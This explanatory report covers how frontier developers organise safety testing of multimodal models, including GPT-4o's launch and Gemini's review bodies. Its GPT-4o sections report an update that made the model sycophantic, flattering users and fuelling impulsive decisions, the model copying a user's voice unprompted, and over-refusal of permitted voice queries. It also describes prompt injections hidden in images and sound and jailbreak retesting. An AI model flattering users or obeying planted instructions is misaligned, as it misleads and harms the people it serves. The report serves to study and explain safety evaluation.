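# How frontier AI developers organise the safety evaluation of large multimodal models

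## How a developer tests a multimodal model before release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Most of their newer models are multimodal, meaning they take in or produce more than one kind of content, such as text, images, audio and video. For example, Anthropic's Claude can take in images but produces only text. The model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) takes in all four kinds and produces video with sound.

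Before a multimodal model is released, the developer's staff test it, senior people judge the results, and someone approves, delays or restricts the release. Outsiders usually play a smaller part. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of protection, most results come from tests the company ran itself.

The basic unit of this work is the evaluation, a repeatable test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software, while safety evaluations measure how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help a stalker. Red teaming is less structured and involves people or programs deliberately trying to make the model do harm or break its rules. Each of the three companies also has a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks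 for, how it tests for them, what protections it then requires and who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Who does the testing

Companies divide safety work among their teams differently, but most do the same kinds of work. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its makers intend, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. Dangerous-capability testers measure how much it could help someone carry out harmful acts such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Product safety and policy staff write the rules on what the model may say or draw, and turn those rules into filters and training examples. Red teamers try to make the resulting system break the rules. Security engineers guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them gets the model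 without the company's filters. After release, a monitoring team watches for misuse and for failures that the tests missed.

Some of these jobs have their own heads. The people who may propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness (the company's word for its work on severe risks) and a Chief Information Security Officer.

A team can train towards any test it can see, even unintentionally, so it matters who runs the test. The team that builds a model runs development evaluations during training to guide its own work. At Google, people outside that team run assurance evaluations. They keep their prompts from the team, and their results inform the release decision. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google DeepMind's specialist human red teamers also sit outside the development team and pass high-level findings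 back to it. The model card also states that expert teams set the child-safety scores a model must reach before launch. Separating the teams does not by itself make the testers independent of the company.

Outside evaluators can supply some of that independence. Anthropic gives them versions of a model with and without training against harmful requests, and uses their findings in its launch decision. In the closest arrangement, an outside evaluator called an embedded assessor works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

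### The order of work

Testing begins with a list of harms. OpenAI counts a single incident as a severe harm if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts the risks into cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model itself. It describes tiers of ability for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. This is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers required safeguards.

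METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets out a possible testing schedule in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law. Its imaginary developer starts assessing risk at the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. The developer runs light, often automated tests each time the effective computing power put into training doubles, and again after each later phase of training. It also tests the model before giving it new tools or letting new teams use it. It does a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another whenever the model or its uses change materially. METR offers the draft as an illustration and does not claim that following it would make the risks acceptable.

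The checks on new tools and new teams exist because of internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model, often before release. A capable model with access to a company's code can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest threshold, regardless of release plans.

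Near the end of training, the developer has a release candidate, the version it means to ship. Testers usually examine other versions too. Anthropic tests several snapshots, copies saved at different points in training, and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. For much of the biological testing of Mythos 5.1, participants worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, so some of the evidence about the released model comes from a closely related version rather than the model itself.

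The developer then adds safeguards, which are measures that lower risk. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) divides them into those inside the model, which come from further training, and those around it, such as input and output filters. The second group also includes checks on account holders and monitoring of use. The developer then has to test again, because safeguards can fail or block harmless requests along with harmful ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the retesting includes prompts that earlier attackers had used to get around a model's refusals, known as jailbreaks, and new attacks from automated red-teaming programs.

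The release decision depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps. If it is above the level OpenAI accepts, the company's policy is to hold the model back until further measures reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. A developer can also release a model with some abilities restricted. Gemini Omni Flash can change what people in a video say, but Google DeepMind restricted that ability at launch while it worked out how to offer it safely.

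After testing, the developer publishes information about the model's safety, some of which is now required by laws in California and the European Union. A system card, published with the model, reports its safety tests; Google calls its shorter version a model card. A risk report gives the developer's argument about the overall risk from its models and may be published at a different time. The most demanding form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A table of test scores is not enough for a safety case, which must also explain why the scores support that conclusion.

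OpenAI monitors its models through automated detection, user complaints, employee warnings, and reports from regulators or the press. A serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities can lead to another assessment. The steps therefore follow at most a rough order, and a developer may repeat several of them both before and after release.

### Broken rules and dangerous abilities

Before releasing a multimodal model, a developer has to find out whether it often breaks content rules, for example by producing hate speech or sexual images of real people, and whether it has reached a capability threshold for severe harm. These are separate questions, because a model that is polite in ordinary conversation can still be capable of helping someone build a weapon, and one that insults its users may lack the capability to help a terrorist.

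Developers test content rules by measuring how often a model follows them. Anthropic sent its new model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often the answer did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% (±0.73 points) through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the company places its own standing instructions ahead of the user's message. Failures therefore fell from about 53 in 1,000 to about 5 with no change to the model's weights, so a reported failure rate needs to specify which setup was tested.

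Developers also have to say which prompts they used. OpenAI builds its main content tests from difficult real conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and runs them without the surrounding filters. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A hard test helps distinguish two good models but is nearly useless for estimating how often an ordinary user will meet a failure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card goes further, reporting automated safety results from development as changes from an earlier model, which shows whether the new model got worse but not how often it fails. Developers need to count refusals too, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts.

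Developers cannot directly test whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, because no company will ask a novice to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Testers instead measure proxies, which are questions and tasks that stand for parts of the dangerous process. This is why a threshold test can more easily rule a danger out than prove it present. Suppose an attack needs five difficult steps and the model would have to supply the skill for all of them. If the model clearly cannot manage one step, a single test is enough to show that the attack would fail. If it manages that step well, the other four are still untested, as are factors a written test does not measure, such as access to materials and hands-on skill. OpenAI acknowledges in its own policy that some tests can help to exclude a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that the model has reached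 it.

A low score can't fully rule out an ability, because it may reflect poor testing. Better prompts, more time or better tools might have raised the score, so OpenAI treats a one-off result as a lower bound on ability. Refusals can also lower a score. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI set its warning line at 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined many of the questions. When testers counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the warning line. The adjusted figure is deliberately pessimistic, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong if it had answered them.

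That test was one of four bearing on the same biological threshold. Astra scored above the cutoff on three and below it on the fourth, and OpenAI thought that two of the four might have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it treated Astra as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic took the same approach with Mythos 5.1. It wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes its comparable threshold, and it applied the corresponding protections anyway.

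Uplift trials, in which testers compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, provide more direct evidence. They are slow and costly, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Assuming that the danger is present is a sensible precaution, but safety then depends on whether the safeguards hold, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may then spend less time discussing whether the model has really crossed the threshold.

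### What pictures, sound and video add

A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive them in fifteen combinations, and a safeguard that works for one combination may fail for another.

Combinations of inputs matter because a sentence and a picture that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, someone looking for a former partner could upload a photograph of a front door and ask "Where was this taken?", which would be a request for help with stalking. A filter that reads only the words and another that scans only the picture could both miss it. OpenAI therefore keeps a set of forbidden requests that combine text and images, and checks whether the whole answer is safe. The image generator in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has a monitoring model that considers the prompt and any uploaded picture together to catch malicious edits.

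Pictures and recordings can also carry prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model handles for a user, hoping the model will obey them. The instructions might be on a web page, but they might also be small print in a photograph or a few words spoken in the background of a recording, where the user never notices them. Models remain vulnerable to these attacks. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tried planted instructions on GPT-6 Astra in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. OpenAI estimates the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model. Those figures cover all kinds of planted instructions and do not separately measure how well the model resists doctored images or sound files.

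Pictures and speech generated by a model can be harmful in themselves. Written instructions for a crime still need somebody to follow them, whereas a convincing fake of a real person does harm as soon as it circulates. OpenAI names more convincing political and sexual deepfakes as the new danger of Images 2.5. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind embed an invisible watermark in what their models generate, which helps people trace a fake but does not prevent anyone from making one.

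Developers also have to adapt tests designed for typed answers when a model replies in images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI told the model to draw an image containing its working and final answer, then graded only the answer. The scores stayed below the company's thresholds for biology and cyberattacks. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could reason correctly but garble the lettering and be marked wrong. Despite the low scores, OpenAI applied the safeguards for a model with high biological capability.

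Some tests for severe harm include images by design. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, has 279 questions, and 172 of them require images. Testing a model that accepts images on the text questions alone therefore leaves out more than half the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the text questions and warns against reading them as a score on the whole test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared safety testing at eight developers in late 2025. Its table shows that Anthropic and OpenAI reported multimodal virology tests, while xAI reported a text-only version for its Grok 4 model.

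### How much a clean result proves

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a developer sees no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

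If a model passes 3,000 test prompts without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the released model handles 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot establish that. To reduce the upper limit to ten failures a day, the developer would need to run 3 million prompts without a failure.

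Small test sets limit how much a good result can show. In the tests of Images 2.5, neither of the two new models let through any unsafe images in the extremism category. OpenAI cautions that sample sizes vary between categories, and the published percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of as few as 39 prompts. If the set was that small, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be nearly 8%. Across all categories, the two models let through 1.09% and 1.41% of attempts, compared with 1.64% for their predecessor, and OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant.

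The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, that the grader detects every failure, and that customers get the same model, with the same instructions and filters, as the testers had. If testers take 100 ideas and reword each one 30 times, and the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts count as closer to 100 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises to nearer 3%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

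A failure rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble real use. Results from 3,000 typed questions don't show how often a model fails with photographs or voice recordings. Deliberately hard prompts may overstate how often ordinary users will see a failure, while ordinary prompts will miss failures that a determined attacker would find. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, the model passes one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget.

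OpenAI is similarly cautious about one of Astra's perfect scores. Testers planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of very hard hacking exercises, and the model never attacked it. The exercises covered two planted services under unusual conditions, and OpenAI concluded that this result was limited evidence of how the model would behave on other tasks.

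## GPT-4o: the 2024 launch and the 2025 update that was withdrawn

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as its first model to handle text, images and sound in one neural network. The public record of how the company tested the model, and how a later update went wrong, is unusually detailed. OpenAI wrote much of it, and employees told reporters some of the rest.

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice feature was a chain of three models. The first turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. OpenAI noted in its launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), that the middle model could not detect tone, background noise or multiple speakers, and could not produce laughter or singing. This limited what users could do but made safety testing easier, because everything a user said reached the middle model as text, and typed tests therefore covered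 most of what the model might do with it. GPT-4o processes the recording directly and generates the voice itself. It could therefore guess at a speaker's background from their accent or answer in a copy of the user's voice, and typed tests would not reveal either behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages. On launch day, customers could send it text and images and get text back. The company held back audio output while it worked on safety and technical issues. It published the full system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

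### Red teaming in four phases

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI organised the work in four phases, each covering different kinds of content.

| Phase | Testers | Model took in | Model produced | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | audio, text | audio, text | single exchanges |
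| 2 | 30 | audio, images, text | audio, text | single and longer |
| 3 | 65 | audio, images, text | audio, images, text | longer |
| 4 | 65 | audio, video | audio | longer, in real time |

The first group tested early versions still in development, the second tested versions with early safeguards, and the last tested near-final candidates. Only the last group used the iPhone app, as a customer would, while the others used an internal tool. Testers examined image generation only in the third phase and video only in the fourth, so both received far less outside testing than speech.

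Red teamers can show that a model can fail in a particular way, for example by guessing a stranger's religion from their voice, but they don't measure how often it does. OpenAI therefore turned some of the findings into scored tests and used others to generate training examples aimed at the weaknesses they revealed.

In its May announcement, OpenAI counted just over 70 outside experts in the red teaming. Red teaming continued for more than six weeks after the text launch, so some of it came too late to affect that release. The later work could still change the voice features, which OpenAI had not yet released.

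### Typed tests read aloud

OpenAI reused its large existing sets of text-based safety and capability tests by converting each prompt to speech with Voice Engine, its own speech generator, and playing the recording to GPT-4o. Staff scored the words of the spoken answer as text and judged the sound itself only when necessary, such as when checking whether the model had copied somebody's voice.

OpenAI describes several weaknesses in this method. A synthetic voice reads equations, code and carefully laid-out text badly, so a wrong answer may result from the reading rather than the model. OpenAI left out or rewrote such prompts. Scoring only the words also misses problems with the sound, such as a stray noise or an unexpected voice.

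Synthetic speech is cleaner than real speech, which is probably the biggest problem with testing on it. OpenAI did check accents by comparing 27 English voice samples, from speakers in a wide range of countries, with three of its official voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did marginally worse with the more varied voices, but OpenAI did not consider the difference significant. Its refusals did not vary with the voice. However, Voice Engine also generated the speech in these tests, and none of them covered emotional speech, background noise or people talking over each other.

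During internal testing and red teaming, OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the recording was poor, noisy or full of echoes, or when the model was interrupted while speaking. OpenAI published no failure rate for these conditions, and its published scores for spoken requests come mostly from easier ones.

### The voice risks and their scores

In one unusual failure, GPT-4o copied the voice of the person it was talking to. In a recording on the web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI saw this only rarely, and no one had asked the model to do it, but a model that can copy a voice by accident could also help a fraudster imitate someone on purpose.

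As a safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to speak only in preset voices it had made with actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice as the model speaks and cuts the model off if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

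A precision of 0.96 can still mean many false alarms in real use, because precision depends on how common the problem is in the test set, and OpenAI does not report this. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier also stopped about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, among 1,000 real conversations with a single imitation, it would stop the imitation and about 42 harmless conversations. OpenAI accepts that the classifier may disconnect more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, and treats this as a quality problem rather than a safety problem.

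A second risk was that people would use GPT-4o to identify speakers by their voices, which would be useful for surveillance. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, with an exception for famous quotations. It should name Abraham Lincoln if somebody recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but refuse to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence. An early version refused correctly in 83% of cases, and the released version in 98%. Correct answers to the permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%, so the released model still refused about one in six of them.

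Outside researchers later found the refusals less consistent than a single score suggests. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) describes two tests of speaker verification, which means checking whether two recordings come from the same person. GPT-4o tended to refuse one test and answer the other, even though they were fundamentally the same.

GPT-4o might also draw conclusions about a speaker from their voice. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse to guess traits that a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, religion or criminal history. It may answer questions about traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent, but should hedge. Accuracy on a test that combined the two rules rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI did not publish separate results for each rule, so readers can't tell whether the remaining 16% were guesses about traits like religion or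 just unhedged answers about accents. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* found that the model refused nearly every request to classify a speaker by age or gender.

The last of the main risks, familiar from text models, was that the model would give forbidden content, such as instructions for a crime, to a user who asked for it aloud. OpenAI relied mainly on its existing text training, which taught the model to refuse such requests, and found that the refusals carried over to speech. It also ran its existing text filter over transcripts of both sides of the conversation.

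The published scores for this risk conflict. The main table in the paper edition of OpenAI's card reports that the model gave a safe answer 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. An appendix to the same document and the main table in the web edition both report 99% and 100%. Audio was about as safe as text in both sets of figures, but the difference between the sets is large. A score of 93% means about 70 unsafe answers for every 1,000 test prompts, while 100%, allowing for rounding, means at most five. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

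OpenAI blocked erotic and violent speech more strictly than the same words in text, because it thought hearing them could do more harm. To do this, it ran a filter on a transcript of the user's request. To avoid reproducing copyrighted songs, OpenAI also built filters to detect music and, during the first limited trial of the new voice mode, told the model not to sing at all. It published no scores for these measures.

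### The framework ratings

OpenAI also rated GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, which at the time had four categories of severe risk and four ratings: low, medium, high and critical. A model's overall rating was its highest in any category. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below once safeguards were in place.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in three categories, and the evidence put it well below medium in each. Testers gave the model 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials of tasks that a model would need in order to copy itself and survive on its own, it completed some steps but never a whole task. For biological weapons, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, randomly assigning them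 help from the internet, GPT-4o or a special version trained not to refuse. OpenAI judged that GPT-4o did not help enough to warrant a medium rating.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which narrowly crossed a threshold OpenAI had set beforehand. OpenAI rated voice persuasion low, based on a study with over 3,800 participants. Recordings of the model shifted opinions 78% as much as recordings of people did, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people.

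The Safety Advisory Group recommended the ratings, which made GPT-4o a medium-risk model that OpenAI could release. OpenAI tested only persuasion in audio as well as text, and relied on text results for the other categories. That is reasonable if speech adds little to a model's ability to hack or explain biology, but OpenAI did not test that assumption.

OpenAI also brought in two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both groups did their testing after the text version was public, so neither could influence the decision to launch it.

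### A week of testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the framework tests to meet its launch date. The account, which the Sun Journal also carried, relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said the safety team was under pressure to rush through the new procedure, and one said the company had "basically failed at the process." OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

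A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the paper a more favourable account. This person said the team had completed the tests within a week, and that this was enough time, although the schedule was "squeezed". Staff had held dry runs in the preceding weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held pointed out that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and said it would allow more time in future. Fortune (2024), also citing people familiar with the matter, later put the testing period at nine days.

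The two sides broadly agree on how long the tests took but disagree on whether that was long enough. The team member's best argument is that OpenAI had a fallback plan. In April the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan gave users real protection, but it kept the launch date the same even if the results were bad.

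The rush probably made little difference to the outcome for this model, since most of its scores were far below the thresholds. But too little testing time can itself lower a score, and a week could easily have been too short for a model closer to a threshold. OpenAI dated its scorecard 8 May, which left five days for anyone to object before the launch.

### How an update came to flatter its users

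OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after its launch, and within a year had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may play to the quirks of the people judging them, so that their answers look better without being better. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

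OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two post-mortems, explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training pushes the model towards answers with higher scores. Different signals reward correctness, safety, and answers that users like. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

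A made-up example shows why the weights matter. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If popularity counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and the model learns to flatter.

The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

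### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and involve no customers, on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly dealt with malicious users and some sensitive subjects, such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

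The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up ratings, direct preferences between answers, and patterns of use, and found that users liked the new model.

Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it, an exercise the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

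Two New York Times reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with its praise. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but left the word out of their formal feedback. In that case, the company had more warning than its own explanation suggests.

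OpenAI then launched the update, which had good scores, even though some experts had a bad feeling about it. The company says it did so because the users who tried the model had responded well, and it now calls this the wrong decision. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to HH every day, and by then the rate of return had become an important measure inside the company. Neither post-mortem names the person who approved the launch.

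The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and the test. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would pass the test by flattering users. The experts' impressions were the only evidence in the review that suggested a problem, and they were not quantified.

A dedicated test for sycophancy could have supplied one, but OpenAI had none in its launch process. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery. OpenAI had also raised the related problem of emotional attachment in its 2024 system card, after early testers said things to GPT-4o such as "This is our last day together." The company promised further study, and later ran a month-long experiment with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT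 most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, whether or not they used voice. By April 2025 OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but updates did not yet have to pass a test based on their work.

### The rollback and the new launch rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives in ChatGPT, which removed much of the flattery. Changing these instructions is much faster than retraining the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

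OpenAI described the restored March version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included this version, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to return to an earlier version and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update can't account for most of these cases, as it was live for only a few days.

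In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to start treating invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as formal reasons to block a launch. It also committed to acting on indirect measurements or its testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the unease about HH could have been enough to hold it back. However, OpenAI set no threshold for how much unease should block a launch, so somebody still has to decide.

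OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might offer some updates first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has since said more about its models than about the launch rule. It told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that work on sycophancy tests was already under way in April and needed to move faster. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said that an October update helped the model recognise people in distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o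 at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has made safeguards in long conversations more reliable. None of this shows whether a poor result on a behaviour test has stopped a launch.

OpenAI also began looking for these problems among its users, whom its investigators had previously checked for things like fraud and foreign influence campaigns. From a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. An A/B test on a small group could easily miss a problem that rare, especially if it only measures how many people liked the answers.

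Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

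## Gemini: who tests it and who approves its release

Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update names the person who approved it. Google is somewhat more open about Gemini, its main family of multimodal models. It has named the committee that approves releases and published some test scores, but has not said how bad a score would have to be for the committee to block a release.

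### The head of AI safety and alignment

In February 2024, Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops Gemini, combined existing and new safety teams into an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. TechCrunch reported at the time that Anca Dragan would lead it. Dragan is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on self-driving cars at Waymo.

The organisation improves models and looks for dangers in them. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Dragan described its parts in an August 2024 summary of their work. The Gemini Safety team trains current models to behave safely. Another team works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Some members research how to keep such systems doing what people intend, and others build and run tests for dangerous abilities. A smaller group studies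 how models should handle people's differing values.

Dragan still seems to be in charge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents the company's approach to safety and security for its new model. The co-author, Raluca Ada Popa, is a computer security researcher.

Dragan, the head of safety, can influence a release but has no publicly documented veto. Her teams can retrain a model that behaves badly and report dangerous test results, which the company has promised to respond to. A committee approves releases. Google's public description of the committee doesn't list its members, so outsiders can't tell whether Dragan has a vote or whether a release could go ahead over her objection.

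### Which bodies decide and which advise

Google has described four bodies that review its most advanced AI work.

| Body | Who is on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | No published list in Google's description | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs in April 2025: Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility | Reviews test results; made release decisions in 2025 |
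| AGI Safety Council | Led in April 2025 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Recommends safety measures; could also approve some response plans in 2025 |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises on long-term questions |

The Launch Review forum has the clearest power, since Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes it as the Google DeepMind body that approves model releases. Products built on a model go through separate reviews, so a new Gemini model might pass the forum once and then face further reviews as Google adds it to different products.

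Six months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) had instead said that the Responsibility and Safety Council gave feedback during development, studied the assurance results and "made release decisions". Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that considers several hypotheses at once before answering. Neither document explains the difference. Google may have moved release decisions to the forum between August 2025 and February 2026, or the council may have been working through the forum all along.

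The AGI Safety Council is mainly advisory. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group that analyses risks and recommends safety measures, working closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. However, the February 2025 edition of the company's safety framework also listed the AGI Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a response plan when a model showed early signs of a dangerous ability. That power would let it insist on stronger safeguards even if it doesn't make the release decision.

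The AGI Futures Council includes the most senior people but is the least involved in any particular release. It makes recommendations to management and to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on subjects such as technical safety priorities and international standards. Having board members on the council therefore does not mean that the board approves each Gemini model.

### Development tests and hidden prompts

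During and after a Gemini model's training, Google DeepMind's development team runs automated tests and asks people to assess the model's answers. Assurance testers outside that team then run their own tests of how well the model follows Google's content policies and of risks specific to particular kinds of content.

The company uses the same arrangement for its image generators. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* says that development tests covered violence, hate and sexual content, and that specialised teams separately designed and ran assurance tests on representation and content safety, including child safety.

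Assurance testers keep their prompts from the development team to prevent overfitting, in which a model improves more on a particular test than it does elsewhere. A team can cause this by training the model on the test prompts, or even just by using the test to choose between versions of the model.

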